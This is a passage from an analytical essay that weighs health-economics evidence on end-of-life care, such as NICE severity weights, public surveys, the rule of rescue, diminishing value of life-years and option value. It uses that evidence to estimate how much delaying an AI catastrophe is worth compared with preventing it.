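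These respondents strongly favored younger patients. A delay is worth less relative to prevention for a child than for a 75-year-old, so if a government also gave more weight to the interests of the young, the credit ratio for the whole population would fall.

Respondents also cared whether patients had had time to prepare. When the dying patient had known the prognosis for five years and the other had only just heard it, support for the dying patient fell from 32% to 24%. In his doctoral thesis, *Valuing health at the end of life*, Shah (2017) concludes that people who favour dying patients may be responding to how recently those patients learned of their illness. This reason applies to an AI catastrophe only if people know that it is coming, because otherwise they would not use a delay to prepare for it.

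### Contrary evidence from Spain

Pinto Prades, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues (2014), in *Valuing QALYs at the end of life*, found more support for dying patients. Interviewers questioned 813 people in southern Spain in 2010. One group compared two treatments that each gave 0.25 QALYs. The first would extend a dying patient's life from three months to nine, at half of full health. The second would raise the quality of life of a patient with a temporary illness from 30% to 80% for six months, after which the patient would recover with or without treatment.

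A small majority (55%) chose to extend the dying patient's life, and this rose to 59% when both treatments lasted 18 months. When people imagined having these illnesses themselves, they would pay an average of €647 for a 10% chance of the six-month extension and €371 for a 10% chance of relief from the temporary illness. About a quarter of the group thought that treating one patient of their preferred kind outweighed treating a thousand or more of the other kind, and these people split almost evenly between the dying patient and the temporarily ill one.

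People valued comfort more than extra time. In a second group, 83% chose palliative care for a dying patient over treatment for a temporary illness. In a third, 64% chose palliative care over extending life. *Are life-extending treatments for terminal illnesses a special case?* reports a similar pattern among about 1,500 people who said how they would spend extra health funding. Of these, 51% put improving quality of life in a non-terminal illness first, 43% put improving it in a terminal illness first, and only 6% put extending life in a terminal illness first.

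The Spanish results support extra weight for patients at the end of life, but more for relieving symptoms than for adding time. That distinction doesn't arise in the standard example, where everyone is healthy until the catastrophe. The results also don't bear directly on the credit ratio, because they compare a short extension with a short illness of equal value in QALYs, not with a cure.

### How ill do patients have to be?

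OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, funded by the industry body ABPI, examines how well NICE's severity weights match public opinion. In a person trade-off survey, 990 people compared patients at different levels of severity with patients who would lose 20% of their future QALYs. They described an illness as severe from a proportional shortfall of about 50% and as very severe from about 65%, while NICE's cut-offs are 85% and 95%.

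The value people placed on a QALY rose with severity to about 1.7 times that of the comparison group at a shortfall of around 65%, then levelled off. The highest weight is the same as NICE's, but it applies from a much lower level of severity. Hayes cautions in the journal version, *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales*, that the results for absolute shortfall are not directly comparable with NICE's discounted figures. The funder's interest in higher weights is another reason to be cautious about the results.

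These lower cut-offs would make little difference to the case for action on AI. Valued ex ante, people in the standard example have a proportional shortfall of about 10%, half that of the study's comparison group. The risk of catastrophe would have to be about 52% for the public to call their situation severe, and 68% to call it very severe. Ex post, everyone already qualifies for the highest weight under NICE's rule.

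*NICE, severity and the politics of value* (Bevan, 2026) reports that about two dozen people took part in a public discussion of severity that NICE commissioned in May 2025. That is too few people to measure what the country thinks, though they can suggest reasons for people's views, and NICE plans no immediate change to the weights as a result. NICE did recommend that its larger survey examine how people's views depend on the size of the gain from treatment as well as the loss. Those results would bear on the credit ratio, unlike most research on severity.

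### Is a short gain worth more than its share of a long one?

In the standard example, a one-year delay gives each person a 10% chance of one more year of life. In expected years, this equals a 1 in 390 chance of 39 more years. Someone who prefers the 10% chance thinks the credit ratio should be higher than 1/39.

Gyrd-Hansen and Kristiansen (2008), in *Preferences for 'life-saving' programmes*, come closest to asking about this choice. They interviewed 2,900 people about imaginary treatments that added between 1 and 180 months of life, with a probability of success between 1 in 180 and certainty. One month for certain and a 1 in 180 chance of 180 months both give an average gain of one month. People did not simply multiply the probability by the gain, but seemed to apply thresholds.

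The value people place on a delay would depend on the kind of threshold they apply. If they disregard gains below a certain length, they might give no value to a six-week delay but full value to a year. If they disregard very small probabilities, they might give no value to a 1 in 390 chance of a long life, and would then value a year's delay much more than a slight reduction in risk. Shah's large experiment found a bonus for reaching three months, which would be consistent with a threshold based on length.

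In a study included in the 2018 review, Pennington and colleagues surveyed 17,657 people in nine countries. Respondents said they would pay considerably more for a year of life when they faced imminent, premature death than for an extra year at the end of their expected lifespan. This supports a ratio above 1/39, because a delay adds the first year after the danger, while many of the years that prevention adds are decades away.

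*Would you save more lives or more years of life?*, published by the vaccine alliance Gavi, reports a global study of who should be vaccinated first. About two-thirds of respondents chose a 55-year-old with 30 years left to live rather than a 75-year-old with ten. On average, they considered saving one 55-year-old as good as saving about two and a half 75-year-olds, whereas counting only life-years would make it three.

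The Spanish survey can provide a similar figure. When the life extension tripled from 6 to 18 months, the average amount people would pay rose from €647 to €1,239 in one group (a factor of 1.9) and from €977 to €1,480 in another (a factor of 1.5). Going from one year to 39 takes about 3.3 triplings. The table shows the credit ratio if value grew by the same factor with every tripling, an assumption no study has tested over so long a range.

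| Basis | Gains compared | Value when the gain triples | Implied credit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | Any | 3 times | 2.6% |
| Gavi | 10 and 30 years | 2.5 times | 4.7% |
| Pinto Prades and colleagues, first group | 6 and 18 months | 1.9 times | 11% |
| Pinto Prades and colleagues, third group | 6 and 18 months | 1.5 times | 25% |

The two higher figures are less credible. Of the people who valued the life extension, 42% gave the same amount for 18 months as for six. Some may have thought the two equally good, but others probably named a sum that seemed reasonable for a serious illness and kept to it, or had no more money to offer. Extrapolating that pattern to 39 years magnifies the error. Gavi's figure covers gains of 10 to 30 years, much closer to what prevention offers, but it reflects both the length of the gain and people's views about age and about treating every life equally.

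A ratio of about 5% is therefore easier to defend than 11% or 25%. Discounting at NICE's usual rate gives nearly the same figure, 4.6%, without any special weight. A special weight should not simply be added to discounting, because both may reflect the same preference for the next year over a distant one.

Some evidence suggests that people want to share gains out, even when this reduces the total. In a study by Richardson and colleagues, also in the 2018 review, people spent a series of equal budgets on four patients facing immediate death. Each budget could add 12 years to the first patient's life, or 8, 6 or 4 years to the life of one of the others. Someone who wanted the most life-years would always choose the first patient. Yet 69% gave one of their first four budgets to the patient who gained least, and the average respondent achieved only 63% of the possible gain. They may have wanted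 to be fair to the four patients, rather than because they thought four years were worth nearly as much as twelve. Delaying a catastrophe and preventing it help the same people, so this kind of fairness would not favour either.

A third question in Shah's 2019 survey removed that sort of fairness as a consideration. Both patients were 49 and had one year left, but one would gain six months and the other twelve. Of the respondents, 56% chose the longer gain, 36% gave the patients equal priority, and 8% chose the shorter gain. Some who gave equal priority were probably not paying close attention. The 189 people who gave that answer to all seven questions about other patients finished the survey in a median of 9 minutes, compared with 14 minutes for all respondents.

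### Small gains for very many people

In a plain count of life-years, tiny gains can outweigh large ones if enough people receive them. Delaying the catastrophe in the standard example by one day would give each person an average of 2.4 more hours of life, or about 2.2 million life-years in total. By that count, the delay is as good as saving 56,000 people who would each live another 40 years.

Voorhoeve (2018), in *Balancing small against large burdens*, argues that a sizeable share of the public thinks saving a life should come before curing any number of minor ailments. He offers one explanation that would justify this opinion and another that would discredit it, and proposes surveys to help decide between them. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2022) found that most of the people they surveyed rejected the view that enough small burdens can always outweigh a large one. Losing a day of life to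 a catastrophe is worse than a minor ailment, but the same objection applies to adding up extra days of life if each day counts as a small benefit.

Officials who allocate health budgets seem to lean the same way. *Distributional dilemmas in health policy* describes a survey with 80 usable replies from health officials. When they had to choose between large benefits for a few citizens and small benefits for many, 56% chose the few and 23% could not decide. When the benefits differed less in size, 35% had no preference and the others divided almost evenly.

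This objection does not affect the credit ratio, because the delay and prevention benefit the same 8.2 billion people. It does affect the comparison of a short delay with other uses of the money, such as the global health programmes whose prices gave the earlier estimate of $0.4 billion for a one-day delay. Someone who refuses to add up single days would not accept that estimate, however many people gained a day. The objection is much weaker for a delay of several years, because each person who would otherwise have died gains substantial time.

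### How the question affects the answer

Small changes in a survey can reverse its result. In Shah's 2019 survey, some respondents had to choose between the patients, and a follow-up question identified those who valued them equally. Among those who had to choose, treating the dying patient was the most common answer, at 39%. Among those who could say at the outset that they had no preference, only 27% to 30% chose the dying patient, making it the least common answer. Diagrams made people more likely to choose a longer life over a better quality of life.

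Answers also changed when respondents imagined that they could be one of the patients. Only 18% preferred to have the treatment available if they had one year left to live, while 41% preferred this if they had five. This conflicts with the large international survey, in which people would pay more to escape imminent death. The personal version of the question is more relevant to AI, because everyone who answers is also at risk.

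The Spanish researchers changed their question after a pilot because interviewers reported that asking people to pay for a treatment certain to extend their lives sounded like "pay or die". The final version offered only a 10% chance of success. The standard example uses the same probability, but the Spanish respondents imagined dying within months unless the treatment worked, whereas people facing a 10% risk of catastrophe will probably live for another forty years whether or not anyone delays it.

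A survey of the public about delaying AI would face the same problem in a stronger form, because one delay has several accurate descriptions. In the standard example, the survey could describe the delay as five more weeks of life on average, which sounds trivial, or as a one in ten chance of another year. It could also describe the delay as averting 820 million expected deaths over the next 18 months, which sounds as good as full prevention unless people are also told that those deaths are only postponed. A sound survey would assign the descriptions at random and report how much the answers differed.

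The survey would also have to account for people's hopes about what the extra time might bring. In their 2015 experiment, Shah and colleagues told people that the patients would have no later opportunity for treatment, because they did not want answers to reflect hope for a future cure. They considered such hope irrelevant to the drugs that NICE usually assessed under its end-of-life rule, since those drugs extended life too briefly for a cure to arrive. Respondents may likewise assume that researchers will use an AI delay to make AI safer. To value postponement alone, the survey would have to tell them that this will not happen, and many might not believe it.

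### What carries over to a catastrophe

The findings about patients near death apply least well to AI catastrophe. They concern people whose doctors have told them they are dying, and choices that leave some other patient untreated. In the standard example, nobody knows whether they are about to die, and choosing between delay and prevention does not set one group of people against another.

The findings about the size of gains are more useful, because a choice between one year and 39 years has the same form whether the cause of death is cancer or AI. They also fit the person-affecting view, since respondents considered what particular people would gain. But the deaths in these surveys leave the rest of the world intact, so the surveys cannot measure how much respondents would care about extinction itself. Anyone who does care about extinction would have a lower credit ratio than their answers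 about patients imply.

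## Can extra credit for short extensions be justified?

People may have good reasons for valuing a short gain at more than its proportional share of a long one, or they may be making a mistake. Philosophers and economists have offered many arguments for giving extra credit to treatments that briefly extend life. Most of them are reasons to favour dying patients over other patients. These reasons apply equally to delaying and preventing a catastrophe, so they leave the credit ratio at about 2.6%. The main exception is the argument that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. This raises the ratio to about 4.7% or 19%, depending on how quickly the value falls, though the higher figure is hard to defend.

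### Cookson's eleven arguments

In 2013 the health economist Richard Cookson examined eleven arguments for NICE's end-of-life premium and accepted none of them. According to Shah's thesis, he rejected seven as irrelevant to a national agency that makes recommendations by systematically assessing value for money. These were the rule of rescue, fair chances, what dying people would pay, other people's concern for the dying, protection against large bills, symbolic value, and the diminishing value of future life-years. The other four were concentration of benefit, dread, time to set one's affairs in order, and severity of illness. He objected that applying these systematically would produce a rule quite different from NICE's.

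Severity comes in degrees, but NICE's rule had a life-expectancy cut-off, so patients with 23 months to live in good health could qualify while patients with 25 months to live in constant pain could not. Concentration of benefit, the idea that a large gain for one person is better than small gains for many, counts against giving extra credit for short extensions.

Cookson accepted that some of the first seven arguments might matter in other settings, such as when politicians respond to an exceptional emergency. An AI catastrophe would be one, so his reason for rejecting them does not settle the matter here. Several still do little for a delay:

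- **What dying people would pay.** Someone who is certain to die next year has little other use for money and might give everything for one more year. They could not offer more than everything for 39 years, so by this measure a delay would be worth as much as prevention. But the payment mostly reflects how much money they have and how little use it will be to them after death.
- **Other people's concern.** Dixon and colleagues suggest that friends and relatives may place a greater value on a dying person's extra time. In a catastrophe they would die too.
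- **Fair chances and large bills.** Patients whose illness responds poorly to treatment may deserve some chance of help, and a public service spares families the cost of buying drugs privately. In a catastrophe everyone has the same chance, and nobody can buy a private delay.
- **Symbolic value.** A government may want to show that it does not abandon people who are about to die. It could show this by delaying a catastrophe, but preventing one would show it better.
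- **Dread.** If deaths that people especially fear deserve extra weight, prevention gains more from it, because it ends the fear. A pure postponement gives people who know about the danger another year of living with it.

### The rule of rescue

The rule of rescue is the idea that we must save people in immediate danger of death even when the money would do more good elsewhere. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* credits the term to the medical ethicist Albert Jonsen, who wrote in 1986 that "our moral response to the imminence of death demands that we rescue the doomed." According to *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*, Jonsen had noticed that decision-makers accepted efficiency arguments about treatments that improve life but resisted them for treatments that save lives.

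*Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* (Sinclair, 2021) gives the example of the Chilean miners trapped underground in 2010. If a minister had refused to rescue them because the cost per life-year was 20% above the normal limit for health care, the public would have protested strongly. Health services follow a similar instinct. By one estimate that Sinclair cites, the same budget would buy 10 QALYs through kidney dialysis or 1,197 through stop-smoking campaigns, yet everyone in Britain who needs dialysis gets it.

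The usual explanation is that the miners are identifiable people, while nobody knows whose lives a smoking campaign will save. Sinclair rejects this using the example of NHS panels that consider requests to fund treatment for individual patients. If a panel funded a drug for one patient, it would plainly be unfair for officials to refuse it to a second patient with the same condition because they had met only the first.

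Sinclair thinks what matters is how concentrated the risk is. People worry more about a vaccine that endangers a susceptible tenth of the population than about one that spreads the same number of deaths over everybody. The miners are also at high risk, and without rescue they would die younger than most people. One objection is that this principle would lead a health service to wait until patients were desperately ill instead of screening them early and treating them cheaply. Sinclair replies that a person can be at high risk before anyone knows it, so screening helps find the people the principle is meant to protect.

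On this account, the standard example is a weak case for rescue before the catastrophe, because everyone faces the same 10% risk, but a very strong one if the catastrophe occurs, because the whole population dies. Either way, delay and prevention help the same people, so the rule of rescue could justify spending more on both without changing the credit ratio. It may even favour prevention, since most people would say that a rescue was unfinished if the rescuers moved the miners to a chamber that would flood a year later.

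### Priority to the worse off

In *Justice and the NICE approach*, Cookson (2015) defends giving priority to the worse off as one of three principles for a health service, alongside cost-effectiveness and non-discrimination. People can be worse off because they are severely ill now or because they have less health over their whole lives. The argument is that the same improvement matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

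People who value equality in itself face the objection that making healthy people ill could satisfy their concern. The objection doesn't apply to those who only give extra weight to gains for the worse off, since they have no reason to harm anybody. In practice, though, this priority can conflict with other principles. Cookson points out that offering a treatment only to poor people might reduce inequality in health, but could seem like unfair discrimination against the rich.

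Priority to the worse off cannot help a government choose between delay and prevention in the standard example, because the same people face the same danger under both. It matters only when the government compares AI risk with other causes of death. Ex ante, a typical person in the example can expect 36.1 more years, so a patient with six months to live is far worse off. If the government gives that patient's QALYs a weight of 1.7, a delay must provide 1.7 times as many QALYs for the same money to match the patient's treatment. Ex post, a person with 39 years left who dies in a catastrophe loses as much as someone of the same age who dies of cancer, so the two have equal claims.

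A concern for the worse off could favour delay in one way. If a person's first forty years matter more than the next forty, then someone who dies at 41 is worse off than someone who dies at 42, and that extra year should count for more than a year at 79. This is a moral version of the diminishing value of life-years, and the calculations below include its effect on the credit ratio along with the others.

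### Fair innings

Alan Williams argued in 1997 for equalising health over whole lifetimes, an idea usually called fair innings, after a side's turn to bat in cricket. Someone who dies at 30 has not had a fair innings, unlike someone who dies at 85. Sinclair's example is a choice between five more years for a 40-year-old and six more for a 70-year-old. Many people would choose the 40-year-old, although this adds fewer years in total.

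Sinclair challenges fair innings as an explanation of why we rescue people, since the rescue services would have tried just as hard if the trapped miners had been 80. A defender can answer that fair innings is one consideration among several, and that we can also have a duty to rescue people who have already had a long life.

Fair innings has two effects on the credit ratio, and they nearly cancel out. Suppose a population has equal numbers of people aged 10, 40 and 75, with 70, 40 and 12 healthy years left, and a government counts each year after age 70 as half a year. For the 40-year-old, a one-year delay is still worth one year, while prevention is worth 34 weighted years instead of 39, so the ratio rises from 2.6% to 2.9%. But the rule also gives less weight to the 75-year-old, for whom delay is worth most relative to prevention, and the ratio for the whole population falls from 2.5%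 to 2.4%.

The fair innings principle makes more difference when a government compares AI risk with other causes. A catastrophe would kill people of all ages, while most cancers kill people late in life. The principle is therefore a reason to spend more on AI risk than on treatments for the old, and more on diseases that kill young children than on either.

### Time to prepare for death

Since the public would rescue 80-year-old miners too, Sinclair looks for another reason and suggests that it is how suddenly they would die. People who are about to die want to put their affairs in order, say goodbye, settle old quarrels and come to terms with their lives. Sinclair imagines two groups of 40-year-olds who will die in a month. One group has known since the age of 20, and the other has just found out. He would rather give nine extra weeks to the second group than ten to the first. This reasoning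 favours short extensions in particular, because a few weeks or months are enough to prepare.

The argument does not support NICE's former rule, because NICE counted from the date of the treatment decision and ignored how long patients had known about their illness. Sinclair argues that it should have counted from diagnosis. The argument is also limited, since he concedes that people might not give up any of their own life-years for the chance to prepare.

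The argument applies to a catastrophe only if people know it is coming, and a credible warning could give them time to prepare even if the catastrophe were not delayed. Some preparations would also be pointless, such as arranging care for children who will die at the same time.

Suppose that people do know, that they would otherwise have no time to prepare, and that preparing is worth half a year of life to them. The delay is then worth 1.5 years if the catastrophe occurs. Prevention is worth 39.5 years, because people who live out their lives can prepare for ordinary deaths too. The credit ratio rises to 3.8%, which is probably near the most this argument can justify.

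### The patients who lose care may be dying too

Every argument for giving dying patients priority faces the objection that the money for their drugs comes from the care of other patients, some of whom are also dying. *NICE's new methods* calls it unfair and illogical that NICE's weights ignore the other patients' losses. Shah cites a similar point from Wailoo and colleagues, who observed in 2009 that raising the threshold for a drug makes the value of other patients' lost health depend on the characteristics of the patients who receive the drug.

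Suppose that a QALY elsewhere costs £30,000 and that dying patients' QALYs get a weight of 1.7. If none of the patients who lose care is dying, the NHS can pay up to £51,000 per QALY for a drug that helps dying patients. If 30% of the lost QALYs belong to dying patients, the average weight of a lost QALY is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.7, or 1.21. The limit for the drug falls to £51,000 divided by 1.21, or about £42,100. The limit for drugs that help other patients also falls, to about £24,800, because some of the patients who lose care get the extra weight. If all the lost QALYs belong to dying patients, the limit for the drug is £30,000 and the weight has no effect.

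NICE could truthfully reply that it does not know who loses care, because local managers decide what to cut. But that is a reason to estimate the share, and zero is the least plausible estimate. Cookson credits NICE with taking some account of the problem in its 2014 proposals, which compared the severity of each illness with that of a typical NHS patient instead of a healthy person. He also explains why the patients who lose out attract so little sympathy. Psychologists have found that concern for victims does not grow in proportion to their number, and that people can care more about one person they can identify than about a thousand they cannot.

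The objection is even stronger for an AI catastrophe, because the people whose care a government cuts to pay for a delay face the same catastrophe as everyone else. If the risk were high enough for the whole population to qualify for a weight of 1.7, the weight would apply to both the losses and the gains and cancel out. Some people would also lose care without gaining anything from the delay. For example, a patient who dies in three months for lack of treatment does not benefit when a catastrophe moves from one year away to two.

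### The diminishing value of extra years

Each extra year of life may be worth less to a person than the one before. Someone with one year to live will try to do what matters most to them, while someone with forty years will also have time for things that matter less. If so, moving a death from one year away to two adds more value than moving it from 39 years away to 40, and a plain count of years undervalues delay by treating those gains as equal. This argument differs from the numbing that Cookson describes, because the thousandth victim of a disaster loses as much as the first, whereas a person's thirtieth extra year may really be worth less to them than their first.

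Economists often describe diminishing value with a power function, in which t more years of life are worth t^(1−c)/(1−c) and c is the curvature. When c is 0, every year counts the same. As c rises, later years count for less, and when c is 1 the formula becomes the natural logarithm of t. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used a curvature of 0.26 in work on the timing of advanced AI.

With c at 0.26, the exponent is 0.74. The division by 0.74 affects delay and prevention equally, so it can be left out. The calculation for the standard example then has three steps:

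1. One year of life is worth 1^0.74, or 1. Two years are worth 2^0.74, or 1.67, and forty years are worth 40^0.74, or 15.33.
2. If the catastrophe occurs, a one-year delay raises the value of a person's remaining life from 1 to 1.67, a gain of 0.67. Prevention raises it from 1 to 15.33, a gain of 14.33.
3. Each gain has a 10% chance of mattering, which cancels out. The credit ratio is 0.67 divided by 14.33, or about 4.7%.

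With logarithmic value, the three amounts are 0, 0.69 and 3.69, so the ratio is 0.69 divided by 3.69, or about 19%. A one-year delay is then worth as much as cutting the risk from 10% to 8.1%. At a curvature of 0.26, it is worth as much as cutting the risk from 10% to 9.53%.

One way to judge these curvatures is to apply them to a gamble with equal chances of one or forty more years of life, an average of 20.5 years. At a curvature of 0.26, the gamble is worth the same as 17 certain years. With logarithmic value it is worth only 6.3, so a person should prefer seven certain years to the gamble. Some people would, but that takes a strong aversion to risk.

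The ratio also depends heavily on how soon the catastrophe is due. The table shows the value of a one-year delay as a share of the value of prevention, for people with 40 healthy years left today.

| Curvature | Catastrophe in 1 month | In 1 year (standard example) | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain count) | 2.5% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.26 | 5.9% | 4.7% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
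| 0.5 | 12.5% | 7.8% | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 42% | 19% | 6.9% | 7.0% |

The choice of curvature matters much less if the danger is ten years away, because people already have ten years and an eleventh adds little more than any other year. The high logarithmic figures come from a delay that doubles a very short remaining life. They grow without good reason as the date approaches, and for a catastrophe due today the logarithm would make a one-year delay worth as much as prevention.

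A deeper objection is that the calculation counts years from today. With logarithmic value, the second year from now is worth 27 times as much as the fortieth. But people who reach that fortieth year will count it as their first, and they will not agree that it was worth so little. Discounting at a constant rate avoids this problem, because the relative value of any two future years stays the same whenever a person considers them.

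Someone who believes in diminishing value can answer by counting years from birth, so that the value of a person's eightieth year stays the same throughout their life. This is also the version that fits a moral concern for people who have had less life than others. But it removes most of the advantage of delay, because adults have already lived through the years that count most. For a 40-year-old who would otherwise live to 80, the ratio is 2.8% at a curvature of 0.26 and 3.6% with logarithmic value.

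If a government applied the curve to people's average remaining life, a short delay would get almost no extra credit. In the standard example, a one-year delay raises that average from 36.1 to 36.2 years, and prevention raises it to 40. On the logarithmic curve, the delay is then worth 2.7% as much as prevention, nearly the same as in a plain count of life-years. The argument therefore needs the ex post approach, in which the government values each possible length of life separately and then averages the values. This approach is reasonable here because economists normally analyse a person's choices under risk this way.

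Diminishing value also overlaps with discounting. Discounting at 3.5% already raises the ratio to 4.6%. Applying a curvature of 0.26 to the discounted years would raise it to 7.3%, but would probably count the same preference for earlier years twice.

### A model with diminishing returns to health

Economists have also proposed building diminishing value into cost-effectiveness analysis itself. The best-known proposal is the Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness (GRACE) model by Darius Lakdawalla and Charles Phelps, who claim (2021) that it removes the need for ad hoc exceptions for end-of-life care, rare diseases and very severe illness. In a standard analysis, raising a patient's quality of life from 0.2 to 0.3 is worth the same as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. In GRACE, improvements in quality of life have diminishing returns, so the sicker patient's gain is worth more.

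Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a year is the square root of its quality of life, though the true curve may be different. Moving from 0.2 to 0.3 then adds 0.101, while moving from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.054, so the sicker patient's gain is worth nearly twice as much. A year at a quality of 0.6 is worth 0.77 instead of 0.6. The life-prolonging drug from the earlier example adds three months at that quality, so its value rises from 0.15 to 0.19, or by 29%. The cure's value stays at 22.1 because the cured patient is in full health, so the cure is worth 114 times as much as the drug instead of 147 times.

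The model therefore gives a typical life-prolonging drug some extra credit because the patients are ill, not because the extension is short. A drug that added twenty years at a quality of 0.6 would also get 29% extra credit. In the standard example, everyone is in full health until they die, and GRACE adds up years of equal quality in the ordinary way, so the credit ratio stays at 2.6%.

The case for the adjustment also depends on how the quality score is measured. The time trade-off, a common method, asks people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state of illness. If they answer six, the score is 0.6. If they value every year equally, their answer shows that a year of that illness is worth 0.6 of a healthy year, and replacing 0.6 with 0.77 would contradict them. The case for GRACE is stronger when the score measures the level of health rather than how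 people value it.

### Why the curvature is hard to measure

The time trade-off cannot measure the curvature for length of life, because people's answers depend on both how much they dislike illness and how they value time. Two people might each accept six healthy years in place of ten years of illness. If one values every year equally and the other has a curvature of 0.26, the first values a year of illness at 0.6 of a healthy one and the second at 0.6^0.74, or about 0.69. Both would give up 40% of their time whether the period was ten years or one, so varying the period would not distinguish them.

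In their review, Dixon and colleagues found small differences in utility between short and long periods. The small size of these differences is evidence against the idea that dying people trade time for comfort at very different rates from other people. But it doesn't help determine whether the curvature is 0 or 0.26, because a power function predicts no difference in either case.

Researchers could instead ask people to choose between a guaranteed number of years and a gamble on living longer, like the one described above. But the answers would reflect how people feel about risk and certainty as well as how they value time. Dixon and colleagues describe a related problem with the time trade-off, loss aversion, which is the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. People who think of their remaining years as something they already have may refuse to give up even a few.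 Economists disagree about whether this is a real preference a health service should respect or a bias it should remove. Some people also become less willing to live in a very bad state of health the longer it lasts, which makes later years look less valuable for a reason that would not apply to healthy people.

Measurements of attitudes to risk over quality of life do not fill the gap, because a person could have strongly diminishing returns to better health while valuing each healthy year equally. *Risk Preferences Over Health*, by Mulligan, Baid and colleagues, measured these attitudes in a survey of a nationally representative American sample because the lack of such estimates had held back the use of GRACE.

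If the value of a gain follows a power function of its length, the earlier survey answers about short and long gains imply curvatures from about 0.17 to 0.63. The higher figures come from the less reliable questions. A curvature of 0.26 is within that range and a reasonable working assumption. In the standard example, it gives a credit ratio between 2.8% and 4.7%, depending on whether the count starts at birth or today. No evidence discussed here supports the logarithmic figure of 19%.

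## What is extra time worth if a cure may arrive meanwhile?

Extra months of life are worth more if they might keep a patient alive until a better treatment arrives. Health economists call this extra benefit option value. They have measured it for several cancer drugs, but most appraisal bodies don't count it. An AI delay has the same kind of value if researchers use the time to make AI safer. In the standard example, a one-year delay that also lowers the risk from 10% to 9% is worth 0.48 of a year per person, nearly five times as much as a one-year delay that leaves the risk unchanged.

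### How one drug can lead to the next

Suppose a better drug for a cancer has a 60% chance of arriving a year from now, and would add two QALYs for each patient who gets it. At that point, 25% of patients on current care will still be alive, compared with 40% of those on a new life-prolonging drug. The life-prolonging drug gives 15 more patients in every hundred a chance of getting the better one, so its option value is 0.15 × 0.6 × 2, or 0.18 QALYs per patient. That is more than the 0.15 QALYs that the three-month extension in the earlier example adds directly.

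Only the 15 additional survivors count toward option value, because the other 25 would have lived to get the better drug anyway. Option value can also be negative. A toxic drug may leave patients too weak for the next treatment, and an antibiotic may breed bacteria that resist later antibiotics.

Thornton Snider, Romley and colleagues (2012) borrowed the term "option value" from finance, where an option gives its owner the right to buy something later. Their example was tamoxifen, which delayed the onset of breast cancer in some patients until more effective treatment was available. Including option value raised the drug's estimated worth from $200,000 to $248,000 for patients who started it in 1999.

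### What the studies found

A later study, *The Option Value of Innovative Treatments for Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Snider, Batt and colleagues, 2017), examines nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer. The researchers estimated survival on older drugs from a registry that covers about 30% of the US population, then used nivolumab's trial results to estimate how much longer patients would live on it. They also projected past improvements in cancer survival into the future. Their estimate of option value is how much those projected improvements would add to nivolumab patients' life expectancy.

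| Advanced cancer | Life expectancy on older drug | Gain from nivolumab | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 18.2 months | 6.3 months | 1.2 months (18% of the gain) |
| Lung, nonsquamous | 11.7 months | 4.5 months | 0.5 months (10%) |
| Lung, squamous | 11.6 months | 7.5 months | 0.4 months (5%) |

These figures are too high because the method does not subtract what patients on the older drugs would gain from living to see some of the same improvements. If the kidney patients on the older drug gained in proportion to their shorter life expectancy, they would gain 0.9 months, and nivolumab's option value would be only 0.3 months. The true difference is probably somewhat larger, since improvements build up over time and favour people who live longer. Bristol-Myers Squibb, which makes nivolumab, paid for the study.

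*Modeling the Ex Post Real Option Value in Metastatic Melanoma* (2021) avoids this mistake by allowing for the gains of patients on the standard therapy. It also uses American patients' health records to look back at what happened instead of forecasting it. It studies ipilimumab, a drug for advanced melanoma that some patients took before later immunotherapies became available. Without those later drugs, ipilimumab gave 1.74 more QALYs than chemotherapy. The table shows how much the later drugs added to that advantage, depending on how long patients had to wait for them.

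| Months until later drugs arrived | Extra QALYs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 0.02 |

Option value therefore ranged from about half of the drug's ordinary value to almost nothing. A short extension is a good way to reach the next treatment only when that treatment is nearly ready. The disease in the melanoma study was also chosen with hindsight, after better drugs had arrived, whereas a health service deciding whether to buy a drug does not know if better ones will follow.

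Fornaro, Federici and colleagues, in *Broadening the Concept of Value*, reviewed the literature up to July 2020 and found eight studies that estimated this kind of option value. The estimates ranged from 7% to 469% of a treatment's conventional value. Such a wide range suggests that the result depends heavily on the disease and the forecast.

### Why appraisal bodies leave it out

Towse's *Real Option Value* (2022) reports that NICE did not include the subject in its consultation before publishing its present methods. ICER lists the chance of receiving future treatments among a drug's possible other benefits but keeps it out of the cost per QALY, citing an "opportunity cost problem" and the difficulty of choosing a weight. The Scottish Medicines Consortium, which appraises drugs for the NHS in Scotland, is a partial exception. It can give credit to a treatment that may keep a patient going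 until a bone marrow transplant or curative surgery, though Towse notes that this may apply only when the later treatment already exists.

*Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower* (Sandman, Henriksson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ten years at a utility of 0.25 and five years at 0.5 both come to 2.5 QALYs. Suppose there is an even chance that after five years a new treatment will raise the utility from 0.25 to 0.75. The longer life is then worth 3.75 QALYs on average, while the shorter one is still worth 2.5 because that patient dies before the treatment arrives.

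They accept that the extra 1.25 QALYs are easy to calculate but oppose paying for them. Patients whose care the health service cuts to fund the drug would certainly lose health now, while other people might gain some later. If those patients also have fatal illnesses, they lose their own chance of living to see a cure, so the health service gains nothing overall and the drug company collects a higher price. Paying for the extra QALYs would also favour drugs that lengthen life over drugs that relieve chronic illness.

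Their most serious objection is that the health service could pay twice for the same health gain. At £30,000 per QALY, the 1.25 QALYs would add £37,500 to the acceptable price of the first drug. If the new treatment arrives, its maker will also expect £37,500 for the same 1.25 QALYs.

Even without double payment, the later drug costs money. In *How Does Option Value Affect the Potential Cost-Effectiveness of a Treatment?*, Li, Basu and colleagues included those costs for ipilimumab. They forecast progress from past survival trends in one version and from drugs already in trials in the other. Including option value raised the QALYs gained by 6.2% and 7.5% respectively, but raised costs by 3.8% and 7.1%, so the cost per QALY fell by only 2.3% and 0.4%. For a drug at £50,000 per QALY, that is £1,150 or £200 less, which would seldom change a decision. If the later drug costs as much per QALY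 as the first, including it leaves the cost per QALY unchanged.

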